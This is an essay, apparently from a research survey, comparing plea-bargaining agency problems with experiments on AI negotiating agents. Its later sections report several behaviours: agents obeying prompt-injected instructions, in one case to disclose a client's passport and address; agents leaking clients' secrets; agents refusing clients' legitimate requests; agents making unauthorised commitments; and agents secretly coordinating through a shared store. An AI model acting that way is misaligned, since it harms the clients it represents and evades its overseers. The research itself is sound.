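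Relations between the two offices were cool. The prosecutor called public defenders "believers" and "kind of a pain", and the defender remembered prosecutors who had betrayed her trust. Lawyers who meet often can also come to dislike each other. Metcalfe suggests that new defence lawyers may go along with a plea to earn goodwill, while established ones no longer feel they have to. If so, a client would be safer with a lawyer the prosecutor knows well.

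Metcalfe's sampling may have produced some of the link between familiarity and trials. The sample included every trial but only about one guilty plea in 65, and two lawyers counted as familiar only if they appeared together more than once in the sample. A pair who handled 200 cases together and took four to trial would appear about seven times, while a pair who handled 200 and took none to trial would appear about three times. The first pair would look more familiar, even though both pairs had worked together equally often.

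The study also doesn't cover sentences, so it can't show whether the trials and quick pleas of lawyers who knew each other were good or bad for their clients. It is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that such lawyers must be settling too easily.

Metcalfe describes a 2010 study of Pennsylvania criminal cases in which Haynes, Ruback and Cusick measured how closely the judges in a county resembled its chief prosecutor. Courts were less likely to imprison defendants where more of the judges shared the prosecutor's sex, age group or political party. Imprisonment was also less likely where judges and prosecutor shared a background in Pennsylvania law schools, but more likely where they shared a background in Pennsylvania colleges.

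Those results don't support the idea that closeness between judge and prosecutor makes courts harsher. They don't cover closeness to the defence, because the measures left out defence lawyers. They also describe whole counties, so the pattern could arise because lenient counties have many judges from the prosecutor's party, without any judge treating the prosecutor differently.

### Salaried, appointed and private lawyers

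Pay and working conditions are easier to separate from friendship, and the evidence on them is better. To represent poor defendants, courts mainly use either salaried public defenders or private lawyers appointed case by case, often for a fixed fee.

A fixed fee gives a defence lawyer a financial incentive to favour a quick guilty plea, even if the prosecutor does nothing to encourage one. A lawyer paid $2,000 for a case earns $200 an hour if the client pleads guilty after ten hours of work, but $20 an hour if the lawyer spends 100 hours finding witnesses and preparing for trial.

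James Anderson and Paul Heaton studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where about one poor defendant in five got a public defender and the rest got appointed private lawyers. The assignment was close to random, so the two groups of defendants should have been similar. Anderson and Heaton reported in 2012 that, compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%.

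These very large differences go against a simple version of Blumberg's theory. A public defender's office faces the same prosecutors every day, so its lawyers should be at least as vulnerable to co-optation as a private lawyer who takes an occasional appointment. Anderson and Heaton pointed instead to the appointed lawyers' low pay, isolation, and reliance on judges for future appointments.

Appointed lawyers' reliance on judges fits part of what Blumberg described. A lawyer who annoys a judge with a long trial may not get the next case, and this dependence can exist without any understanding with the prosecutor. The Philadelphia comparison can't show how much of the gap came from this dependence rather than from the fee or colleagues' help, because appointed lawyers differed from public defenders in all three ways.

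Amanda Agan, Matthew Freedman and Emily Owens studied a large Texas jurisdiction where many private lawyers took both court-appointed cases and clients who hired them directly. This let them compare the same lawyer's results in both kinds of case. Defendants with appointed lawyers got worse results overall. Differences between the cases explained much of the gap, but the same lawyer also tended to do worse when appointed than when privately hired. The tendency of weaker lawyers to take appointed work explained less of the gap.

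The design resembles the comparison of real estate agents' own homes with their clients' homes, and it has a similar weakness. Sales records can miss differences between homes, such as a new kitchen, and court records don't capture every difference between defendants. A defendant who can pay a lawyer may also be out on bail, have a job to mention to the judge, and call the lawyer's office every week for news.

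Still, the comparison holds the lawyer's relationships with the prosecutor's office constant, since they are the same whoever is paying him. If he gets a worse deal for the appointed client, those relationships are unlikely to be the whole reason, unless he saves his favours for clients who pay or repays them by accepting worse deals for clients who don't.

Blumberg's figures also suggest that pay matters. Lawyers hired by clients suggested a guilty plea at the first meeting in 35% of cases, legal aid lawyers in 49%, and court-assigned lawyers, who often got no fee, in 60%. But only 47 defendants had assigned lawyers, and hired lawyers may have waited because they still had to collect their fees.

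### What public defenders say

Ask defence lawyers whether relationships matter and the answer depends on how the question is put. The researchers behind *The Shadow Bargainers* first interviewed defenders in eight offices. One said that there were prosecutors who would give her a better deal because of their relationship, and others from whom she would get "a very bad offer" for the same reason. Another got deals that other lawyers didn't, because prosecutors trusted him. [Both accounts describe an effect on clients.]

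The researchers then surveyed public defenders in 13 states, and 579 replied. The defenders rated 24 possible influences on the result of a negotiation. They rated their own caseload lowest, and the reputations of the two lawyers and the relationship between them near the bottom. They rated the client's wants and needs far higher.

Neither set of answers settles the matter. Only 26% of the defenders replied, probably the more conscientious ones, and few lawyers like to admit that a client's sentence depended on whom they got on with. Interviewees, on the other hand, tend to tell their best stories, and a remarkable deal from a friendly prosecutor makes a better story than 50 ordinary ones at the going rate.

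Both could also be accurate. If a defender's clients get sentences two months shorter when the prosecutor likes her and two months longer when the prosecutor doesn't, her relationships matter a great deal to each client but don't change her average result. Nardulli's comparison of insiders and outsiders would not detect this either.

Emmelman's *Trial by Plea Bargain* (1996) gives a more detailed picture of loyal bargaining. Between 1984 and 1988 she observed about 15 court-appointed lawyers who worked for a non-profit corporation in southern California. They met the same prosecutors and judges constantly, and they too had a clear idea of what each type of case was worth.

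Defence lawyers used that knowledge to refuse offers. One lawyer explained that a first car theft was worth a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime. If the prosecutor offered a felony conviction with time in the local jail, which an outsider might have thought generous, the client might as well go to trial, because no judge in the area would send a first-time car thief to prison.

When an offer was too high, defence lawyers carried on with the case. They might question witnesses at a preliminary hearing, file a motion or wait for a more lenient prosecutor to take over, and then bargain again. Some cases went through several rounds, so a seemingly quick agreement in the corridor could come after months of litigation.

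Emmelman chose a group of defence lawyers with a reputation for good work. She argued from observation and interviews that their methods served clients at least as well as trials, but she did not compare sentences. Still, the group is a clear counterexample to the idea that regular contact with prosecutors must turn a defence lawyer into a double agent.

Grodensky's *A Study of Plea Bargaining, Political Power, and Case Outcomes* (2023) describes similar tactics among public defenders in North Carolina, including holding out for trial and taking a case to a more senior prosecutor. The leverage these tactics gave depended on the defender's reputation, skill and relationships, the prosecutor's attitude, and the district's policies. In one office with a reforming chief prosecutor, staff reduced punishment mainly by dropping weak and minor cases before bargaining began, so friendship between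 the lawyers could not explain that reduction.

### Co-optation and the other explanations

The trial penalty best explains why guilty pleas are so common. It gives even a perfectly loyal lawyer a reason to recommend pleading guilty, and it fits Heumann's finding that trials were rare in quiet courts as well as busy ones. Heavy caseloads probably reduce the quality of lawyers' preparation more than they increase the number of pleas.

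Pay and working conditions are the best-supported explanation for differences in how well lawyers serve their clients. In the Philadelphia study, lawyers were assigned to cases almost at random, and the Texas study compared the same lawyers across different cases. Both studies point mainly to one-sided agency problems, which dependence on judges may make worse. Inside knowledge helps some clients, as Emmelman's example of the car thief shows, but nobody has measured its average value.

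Co-optation is harder to judge because Blumberg used the term for several things at once. There is reasonable evidence that defence lawyers depend on the court for their living, and that this affects what they do. There is little evidence that they trade one client's sentence for another's, or for a prosecutor's goodwill. The favours fieldworkers recorded were mostly about dates and fees, and when defenders talk about friendly prosecutors, they usually mean ones who gave their clients a better deal.

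These explanations can also support each other. The judges and prosecutors who benefit from quick pleas are partly responsible for the trial penalty. A judge told Metcalfe that the system couldn't cope if every case went to trial, so a public defender's office that refused all offers for a month could probably force prosecutors to improve them. But each client who took part would risk a much longer sentence, mostly for the benefit of later defendants. A lawyer with a duty to the present client can hardly recommend that, so the going rate survives even if no lawyer betrays a client.

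Fieldworkers and statisticians disagree most about whether a defence lawyer who knows the prosecutor gets a different result. Fieldworkers saw widespread cooperation and assumed that it produced pleas. But the records show that insider status had little effect on plea terms and, in Florida, that lawyers who had met before went to trial more often. One reason for the disagreement may be that fieldworkers rarely saw the same lawyer deal with a stranger.

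When Metcalfe did the interviews, the Florida office had recently begun pairing its felony defenders with prosecutors at random. Random pairing would come very close to comparing a familiar defender with an equally able stranger. With complete records from such an office, researchers could compare the sentences and dismissals that the same defender obtained from prosecutors she knew well and from prosecutors she had just met.

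## Experiments with AI agents acting for different people

Researchers can give two copies of an AI agent the same client and the same instructions, change one thing about the deal for one of them, and compare the results. Researchers who study human brokers and lawyers can't rerun a deal this way.

Researchers have mostly used this freedom to study how well one agent serves its client in a single deal, the AI version of the one-sided agency problem. A few have let the same agents deal with each other repeatedly, and some of those agents began to trade favours.

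### One market run four times

Before Project Deal began, Claude spent less than ten minutes interviewing each of the 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent. Anthropic then ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of the runs, including the one whose 186 trades people carried out, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. The other two runs, whose trades nobody carried out, compared Opus with Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, by giving each person an even chance of getting either one.

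In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus, which asked $60 and had several agents bid the price up, and for $35 through Haiku, which asked $40 and was talked down by a buyer. The 44 items that sold once through each model in the two mixed runs sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

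By the wider estimate given earlier, a seller gained $2.68 by having Opus rather than Haiku, and a buyer saved $2.45. If these effects simply add up, they nearly cancel when both sides have the same model, and two Opus agents would settle on a price only 23 cents higher than two Haiku agents would. The effects of opposing lawyers in New Jersey's police pay disputes cancelled out in much the same way.

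Participants hardly noticed which model they had. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus had made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could compare the results of all four runs when they chose, which a real client never can. But price may not have mattered much to them, since somebody who gets a book she wants probably doesn't mind paying $2 extra.

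The participants were real people with separate interests, and those with the weaker model did worse because their own agents were less able. Anthropic adjusted its price estimate for the item, the run and the model on each side, but not for whether two agents had already done a deal together, so the estimate can't show any effect of familiarity. The estimate may also overstate the effect of the model, because agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

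An agent can also fail because it doesn't know what its client wants. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. For the later Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked how often each agent put two books in the same order as its owner did. The agents got 61% of pairs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

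Anthropic considers this good for such a short conversation, but it concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. An owner can therefore end up with the wrong book even if nobody on the other side did anything wrong. Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

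### Secrets, pressure and refusals

Clients need an agent to be loyal as well as good at haggling. Several groups have tested loyalty directly by giving an agent a client with a secret and a counterpart who tries to uncover it.

Li and Shi built a test of 75 such situations, called PrincipalBench. Another AI plays the counterpart and probes, flatters or invents deadlines. The agent can fail by revealing a secret, including in an advertisement it drafts, by giving way on price, by hinting that its client is keen to sell, or by naming a witness who expected confidentiality. Some situations test whether the agent is too guarded, for example by refusing to summarize the client's own notes for her because they are private. Two AI judges decide whether the agent has harmed the client.

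Thirteen models split into two groups, with one model in between. Nine harmed the client in fewer than 20% of runs, and three did so in 54% to 75%. The worse group hardly ever leaked. Its models revealed a secret in 3% of runs, compared with 12% for the better group, but they refused a legitimate request in 67% of runs, compared with 14%. On new situations that Li and Shi wrote later, GPT-5 harmed the client 93% of the time. The split did not follow the companies that made the models, since Qwen3-32B was in the better group and the later Qwen3.5-27B in the worse one. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

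PrincipalBench counts leaks but doesn't measure how much they harm the client. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measured this by replacing the AI counterpart with a program that follows fixed rules. The agent might be disputing a bill, claiming back a deposit or selling something. It knows the worst terms its client will accept, a better figure at which it may agree without asking the client, and some private facts. A second program plays the client, and the agent can consult it at any time. If the agent reveals its client's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

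The score for a deal, which Liu calls the surplus, is

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the deal, r is the client's limit and v* is the best a faithful agent could have got. In the invented house sale, r was $400,000 and v* was $412,000, so the deal at $407,000 has a surplus of 0.58. An agent that told the buyer's side about the $400,000 minimum would get $400,000 and a surplus of zero.

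Liu wrote a simple rule-following agent that never disclosed the limit. It got the right outcome without breaching a duty in 92% of cases, with an average surplus of 0.70. When the agent stated the limit in one added sentence but otherwise behaved the same, its surplus fell to zero. Adding such a sentence to the first message of two small AI models cut their surplus by 0.30 and 0.32, counting only cases where they reached a deal with and without the sentence and had not already revealed the limit. In the house sale, that would cost the seller $3,600 to $3,840. These figures are close to a worst case, because the opposing program exploits a disclosed limit more fully than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to use one.

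Seventeen models that anyone can download then took the test. The best, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of cases, and the worst did so in 6%. The models breached at least one duty to the client in 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached, although 29% of the agreements with a breach still left the client better off than at her limit.

The models were much better at respecting the client's minimum than at keeping it secret. They accepted less than the minimum in 1% to 26% of cases but disclosed it in 2% to 80%. In one dispute, an internet company offered a credit of $140. The agent proposed $165, then threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to "at or above $145". The company paid $145. Agents also had trouble adapting to new instructions. When the client raised her minimum during the negotiation, 13% of later agreements met only the old one.

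Liu played each situation with seven different tactics to see which kinds of pressure worked. False deadlines and invented company policies made almost no difference. The most effective tactic was prompt injection, in which the counterpart's message contains text written as an instruction to the AI. In one message, the counterpart announced an automated compliance check and asked for the client's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Agents obeyed such instructions in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

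An agent that obeys a hidden instruction helps the other side at its client's expense but gains nothing from it, now or later. It has been fooled, like an estate agent whose bluff a rival can read. The counterpart is a program with no record of earlier deals, so familiarity cannot explain any of the losses in this test. The clients are also simulated, though the test does measure how much they lose.

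### What instructions and training change

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be loyal. Li and Shi wrote seven rules after studying more than 50 failures, and the rules held harm to 19.4% for Claude Sonnet. They also trained small models to imitate a larger one following the rules. With both methods, versions that leaked less refused more of the client's own requests, and no version was good at both. Liu found a similar trade-off after giving the same rules to Qwen3.5-9B. The model breached fewer duties, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and its overall success rate fell by 7 percentage points.

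Liu also tried a program that blocks any agreement the client has not authorised. It stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing to prevent disclosure, because it didn't read the agent's messages.

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models using feedback on what an opponent could learn from their replies. The model wrote several replies to the same message. A second AI, which had never seen the client's secrets, read each reply and wrote down what it could infer about the client. A judge compared those inferences with the real secrets and rated how useful the reply was. Training then made the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above average.

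Leakage is the share of the secrets that the opponent recovered, with more weight on the damaging ones:

L = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each weight w ranges from 1 for a minor secret to 3 for a serious one, and each s ranges from 0 if the opponent learned nothing to 1 if it learned everything. The reply's reward is its usefulness U minus half of L.

Suppose a tenant's agent is hiding the highest rent she can pay (weight 3), the date by which she has to move (weight 2) and her dislike of the only other flat she has seen (weight 1). From one reply, the landlord's side works out the rent exactly and gets a vague idea of the date, which scores 0.33. Leakage is (3 + 0.66) / 6, or 0.61. If the reply was fairly useful (U = 0.67), the reward is about 0.37. An equally useful reply that leaked nothing would earn 0.67. A refusal would earn 0, less than the leaky reply, so the model has no reason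 to avoid leaks by refusing.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to resist manipulation. In these exercises, the agent chooses among options, such as investments, for its client after reading material that includes fake endorsements or false urgency. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes changed its financial advice because of this material, despite having information that the client needed to keep cash available.

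| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Right choices before training | Right choices after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 19.3% | | 84.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 11.3% | | 87.9% | |

The trained models' replies also became more useful. The second AI's guesses seem to have been essential. When Huang and colleagues removed the guesses and had the judge check replies directly against the list of secrets, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher. Training a model in mathematics instead didn't make it reliably more loyal. The models didn't learn to protect secrets by lying, as false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training.

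These results cast some doubt on whether the trade-off between leaking and refusing is unavoidable. On PrincipalBench, the trained Qwen3-4B harmed the client in 12.0% of runs, down from 41.7% before training. It ignored 11.1% of legitimate requests, down from 41.7%, and leaked slightly less. The small model Li and Shi trained, which was twice the size, harmed the client in 30.6% of runs. But Huang and colleagues trained only small models, which had plenty of room to improve, so the trade-off may still hold for the best models.

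This training scores each reply separately, against an opponent that doesn't remember the agent, so the model gets no practice with counterparts that offer to return a favour later. It could learn to keep every secret from strangers and still push less hard against a regular partner.

### Agents that hire each other

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) lets agents build up regular partnerships in a market for work such as coding, data analysis and document editing. The market has 25 agents based on five different models. In each round, an agent receives tasks from its client that it must hire another agent to do. It invites sealed bids, chooses an agent and inspects the finished work. It must pay at least half of the agreed price and can decide whether to pay the rest.

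Every agent both hires and works for other agents, keeps notes from round to round, and can see how potential partners have behaved. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

These conditions suit an exchange of favours. For instance, two agents could pay each other in full for poor work and leave their clients with it. By the end of 24 rounds, many pairs had hired each other, far more than the roughly 8% that Liu and colleagues would expect from random trading. They infer that agents looked for partners they could trust.

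However, two agents may hire each other without trading favours. An agent that is good at coding may hire one that is good at data analysis, and the second may hire the first for its coding. Busy agents will also tend to hire each other by chance, just as the busiest estate agents in Massachusetts often met. A baseline that treats all agents as equally active would make this chance hiring look like favouritism.

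The losses that Liu and colleagues did measure fell on the agents doing the work. For about 14% of adequate work, the hiring agent paid less than 95% of the agreed price. Some of this underpayment was probably due to poor judgement, because agents found it hard to tell mediocre work from bad. Either way, underpayment is a sign of conflict between the two agents, not collusion. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to finish richer, which fits Gilson and Mnookin's idea that a cooperative reputation is valuable, though richer agents can also better afford to pay in full.

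Clients seem to have done reasonably well overall. Finished work was better than when each agent did its own tasks, and the value of a task after computing costs was 1.58 times as high. But these results compare having a market with having none, so they don't show whether the partnerships left clients worse off. To test that, Liu and colleagues would have had to compare the work an agent bought from a regular partner with work it bought from an equally able stranger, which they did not do.

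Another of their experiments shows that agents can favour each other without any shared history. When agents could see which model each potential partner was based on, they traded much less with other models and mostly hired agents based on their own model. Neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected.

### Favours over a shared computer

Agents have traded favours more openly when competing for computer time. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep apart. The agents turned a shared store of software into a message board, invented signals such as HOLD and VETO, and pressed each other to keep promises. Those agents worked inside one company, whereas *SCARCE* gives each agent its own task and deadline, so an agent that helps another can hurt its own task.

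Five agents each try to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. They can learn how it works only by running it, and they share one machine that serves one agent at a time. Before each turn on the machine, every agent states how long it needs, which place in the queue it wants and how much it will bid from a private budget of 1,000 credits. Agents can then send each other private messages before each votes on the order. Time spent waiting counts against an agent's deadline, which is usually 25 minutes.

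Kumar and colleagues told the agents to treat bids as the main consideration, but the newer models soon made other arrangements. One agent accepted a worse place to "bank the goodwill" for a later round, when it expected to need the machine more. Another kept an earlier promise that no longer suited it, explaining that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Pairs agreed to take turns, and occasionally two agents backed each other against a third with an equally good claim.

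AI judges read the transcripts and recorded the share of negotiating rounds in which each kind of behaviour appeared.

| Model | Exchange of favours | Forming an alliance | Shutting out another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | none |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | none | none |
| Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Haiku 4.5 | none | none | none |

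The older and smaller models mostly relied on simple rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. More capable agents may therefore be more likely to trade favours, though eight models are too few to be sure. Kimi K3 is more than twice the size of Kimi K2.6 and behaved very differently, but the two GLM models are the same size and differ from Kimi K2.6 just as much.

As with Galanter's lawyers, whether these favours resemble delegate collusion depends on who benefits when the other agent returns them. If an agent gives up its place in one round and gets a better place in the next, the task it delayed also benefits. Many of the bargains in SCARCE could work this way, including one "for the rest of the subrun", meaning until the current task ended. But agents in SCARCE also move on to new tasks and can remember earlier ones. If each task belonged to a different person, a favour given during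 one task and returned during the next would delay the first person's work and benefit someone else.

Some agents made concessions and got nothing in return. One agent outbid its rival, offering 300 credits, but let the rival go first because the rival was close to its deadline. This may be considerate, but a client paying for speed might object. Kumar and colleagues point out that agents made such commitments without authority from the people they would be acting for.

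They also compare turn-taking between two agents to bid rigging, in which firms agree whose turn it is to win an auction. Bid rigging usually harms the person running the auction. An alliance in SCARCE could likewise harm a third agent's client without harming the allies' own clients. That would be collusion in the computer scientists' broader sense but not delegate collusion.

Late in a run, the alliances tended to break down into bidding wars. The theory of repeated games predicts this when both sides know the end is near. It could also be a side effect of the experiment, because after each task the agents wrote a report on what had gone wrong, which encouraged them to drop any strategy that had not completed the task.

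The experiment is good evidence that current models will start trading favours without being told to. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the favours made agents more or less likely to finish their work, so it is unclear whether any client would be worse off.

### Memory and trust

Agents need memory to trade favours, and Kumar and colleagues ran their experiment with and without it. GLM-5.3 exchanged favours in 18% of rounds and formed alliances in 27% when it could remember earlier rounds, but did neither when it could not.

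Removing an agent's memory makes every counterpart a stranger to it without changing how able those counterparts are. This is closer to the ideal comparison than anything researchers have managed with lawyers or brokers. But the agent also forgets which rules the group has adopted and what it has learned about winning a place in the queue. And the comparison measures only how agents behaved, not what happened to their tasks.

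In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) removed a narrower kind of memory. In their experiment, the same five parties, including a company, a funding ministry and local communities, negotiate over a series of projects. Each project involves five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needs four of the five votes. Every party has a private scoring of the options and a minimum score below which it would do better with no deal. One party secretly wants the talks to fail.

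After each game, agents rate their trust in each of the others from 0 to 1 and carry these scores, but not the transcripts, into the next game. In two of the three scoring methods, the new score is a weighted average of the old score and a score for the agent's latest behaviour. If the old score has a weight of 0.7, an agent that starts at 0.5 and earns 0.1 in one game drops to 0.38, and a second such game takes it to about 0.30. The third method calculates the score from the number of good and bad acts. Other agents play the same games without scores, which shows what difference the scores make.

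Agents with trust scores identified the saboteur within a few games, but they did not reach significantly more agreements unless somebody told them how to use the scores. Guidance raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues call the difference between the agreement rate agents achieve with their scores and the rate they could achieve with the same scores the trust–agreement gap. For example, if agents agree in 50% of games but would agree in 70% with better guidance on using their scores, the gap is at least 20 points, and they could have avoided at least two-fifths of their failures to agree.

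A high agreement rate can mean that agents are giving too much away. In the baseline games, GPT-5.4-Mini reached a deal 99.5% of the time when it answered without reasoning first, but the rate of deals in which someone accepted less than their own minimum was 67.8%. With reasoning, it reached a deal 95.5% of the time, and the rate of such deals fell to 14.7%. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed in only 47% of games and never accepted less than its minimum.

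This experiment comes closest to the one needed to detect delegate collusion, because it varies what agents carry over from earlier dealings and counts deals that leave a party worse off than no deal. The parties are only roles in a simulation, but each has its own interests. An agent deciding how to vote sees how much it trusts the party making the proposal, so it could accept worse terms from a party it trusts, which would be a mild version of the risk clients face when their delegates know each other.

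Still, the main result is how often the parties agreed, not how well each of them did. The experiment is also meant to help honest parties resist a saboteur, which is nearly the opposite of two delegates looking after each other. Every pair in the group has met the same number of times, so pairs that have met often can't be compared with pairs that have met rarely.

### Changing only the partner

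None of these experiments varies only how often the same two agents have dealt with each other and then measures what their own clients lose. The tests of single deals measure the client's loss, but the agents in them have no history with each other. Most of the experiments with repeated dealings include that history but don't connect it to a client's loss.

An experiment that did both would be fairly simple to build. In the invented house sale, the same model could act as the seller's agent every time, with the same house, buyer's agent and $400,000 minimum. In half of the sales, it would have notes on a dozen earlier deals with that buyer's agent, and in the other half, equally long notes on a dozen similar deals with other agents. A lower price in the first half would show that familiarity had cost the seller money.

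The researcher could then separate the effect of past dealings from that of expected future ones, which isn't possible with sales and court records. They would tell half of the familiar pairs that they would meet again next month, with new clients, and the other half that this was their last deal. If the price fell only when the agents expected to meet again, the seller's agent would probably be expecting a favour in return. If it fell just as much in a last deal, the buyer's agent may have learned to recognise a bluff, or the two may have got into the habit of going easy on each other. Following the pairs into the next sale, with the sides reversed, would show whether the buyer's agent returned the favour.

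If familiar agents gave away $5,000 in one sale out of ten, and prices otherwise varied with a standard deviation of $5,000, such an experiment would need about 1,600 sales in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Few pairs of estate agents do that many deals together in a lifetime, but Liu ran 1,435 negotiations on each of 17 models.

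## Which mechanisms would carry over to AI delegates

An estate agent both negotiates the sale and collects the commission, and may take a low offer to save a week's work. When an AI delegate negotiates, the company that supplies it collects the money. Whether a human failing carries over therefore depends partly on how training has shaped the delegate's behaviour and partly on what its supplier stands to gain.

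An agent's tendencies can differ from its supplier's interests. If an agent reveals its client's minimum price because it defers to whomever it is talking to, the supplier earns nothing from this and may lose customers. A supplier that earns a fee on completed deals wants them to close quickly, but the agent gets none of the money and may have no tendency to hurry. The supplier's interest affects the client only if it shapes the agent's instructions, its training, the order in which it lists products or the time it can spend on a task.

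An agent can come to work against its principal's interests without anyone planning it. Suppose a company tests two versions of a shopping agent and keeps the one that completes more sales. If that version succeeds by settling for higher prices, the company has unintentionally picked the worse bargainer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, lists "adaptation pressures" among the risks. When agents deal with each other repeatedly, strategies that extract more value tend to win out, whether or not the agents' principals would approve.

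### How suppliers charge

In September 2025, OpenAI added Instant Checkout to ChatGPT, which let people buy products without leaving the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the shop paid a small fee on each completed purchase and the shopper paid no fee. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* that the fee for shops using Shopify's software was 4% of the sale from late January 2026. Amazon typically charges its sellers 15%, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*.

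Hardly any shops paid the 4%. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gives two counts of the Shopify merchants using Instant Checkout, a dozen and about 30, out of millions. Walmart found that its conversion rate was three times lower when shoppers bought inside ChatGPT than when they were sent to its own website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI was scaling the feature back by March 2026, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

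Other suppliers, such as Li's employer Pine, charge the client. According to Pine's *Pricing & Billing FAQ*, customers on a monthly plan pay 20% to 30% of what the agent saves on their bills, while customers on an annual plan pay no percentage. Pine's *Lower your bills* gives the example of a customer who saved $180 a year and paid $36.

Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* contrasts OpenAI's fee with Google's product listings, which are free to shops because advertising funds them, and with a Perplexity shopping feature only for paying subscribers. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, the software company Intercom instead charges businesses 99 cents each time a customer confirms that Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, has solved the problem.

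| Product | Who pays the supplier | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout, for Shopify merchants | The shop | 4% of each completed sale |
| Pine, monthly plan | The client | Subscription, plus 20–30% of savings on a bill |
| Pine, annual plan | The client | Subscription only |
| Perplexity's shopping feature | The client | Subscription |
| Intercom's Fin | The business that uses it | 99 cents for each problem solved |

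### Small shares and cheap effort

Human agents neglect clients when they do all the work of pursuing a gain but keep little of it. An AI agent has no free time to lose, so the cost of more effort falls on the supplier, which pays for computing and phone calls.

Suppose one more call to an internet company costs the supplier $2. If the supplier keeps 1.5% of the saving, the share of a house price that an American estate agent keeps, the call must save the client $133 for the supplier to break even. If it keeps 20%, the call must save only $10. On Pine's monthly plan, the delegate's supplier therefore has a much larger stake in the result than most house sellers' agents do.

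Pine exaggerates when it tells customers that its incentives are "100% aligned" with theirs. If a call that costs Pine $2 would save the customer $8, the customer would keep $6.40 and Pine would receive $1.60, losing 40 cents on the call. On the annual plan, a bigger saving earns Pine no extra fee, so its main financial reason to make the call is the hope that a satisfied customer will renew.

A different problem arises when the other side pays the agent's supplier a fee. Suppose a shop pays the supplier of a shopping agent 4% of each sale, and a client wants a jacket that costs $100 in one shop and $90 in another. If both shops pay the fee, the supplier loses 40 cents when the agent sends the client to the cheaper one. If the cheaper shop doesn't pay it, the supplier loses the whole $4. The supplier is therefore tempted mainly to favour shops that pay, much as American buyers' agents steered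 clients away from houses with low commissions.

OpenAI said that the fee did not influence ChatGPT's product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference. But in the same announcement, it listed Instant Checkout among the factors ChatGPT considered when several shops sold the same product. OpenAI's stated reason was the user's convenience, and an easier checkout does have some value to shoppers. Still, it is hard to see how an outsider could tell whether ChatGPT favored a shop for its convenience or because it paid the fee, since the shops with the easier checkout were also the ones that paid.

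The problem seen with human agents would return in full if a supplier charged a flat fee and cut costs by limiting how long each AI agent could bargain. A habit of finishing early, picked up in training, would affect the client in the same way even if the supplier gained nothing from it. Both could happen without any cooperation from the agent on the other side.

### What the client can't check

Sellers follow an estate agent's advice because the agent knows more than they do about what the house could sell for. A client who sends an AI agent to bargain is in much the same position. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), warns that agents could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, and that closely personalised advice could make the steering harder to notice. In Project Deal, people represented by the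 weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals as just as fair as people with the stronger model did.

An AI delegate leaves better records than a lawyer who settles a claim over the phone. The client can keep every message and have another AI system check them for a disclosed secret or a needless concession. This check is inexpensive and should catch the crudest failures. But a transcript can't show what a tougher agent would have got. In the invented house sale, the messages would show a polite discussion that ended at $407,000, but not that the buyer was willing to pay $412,000.

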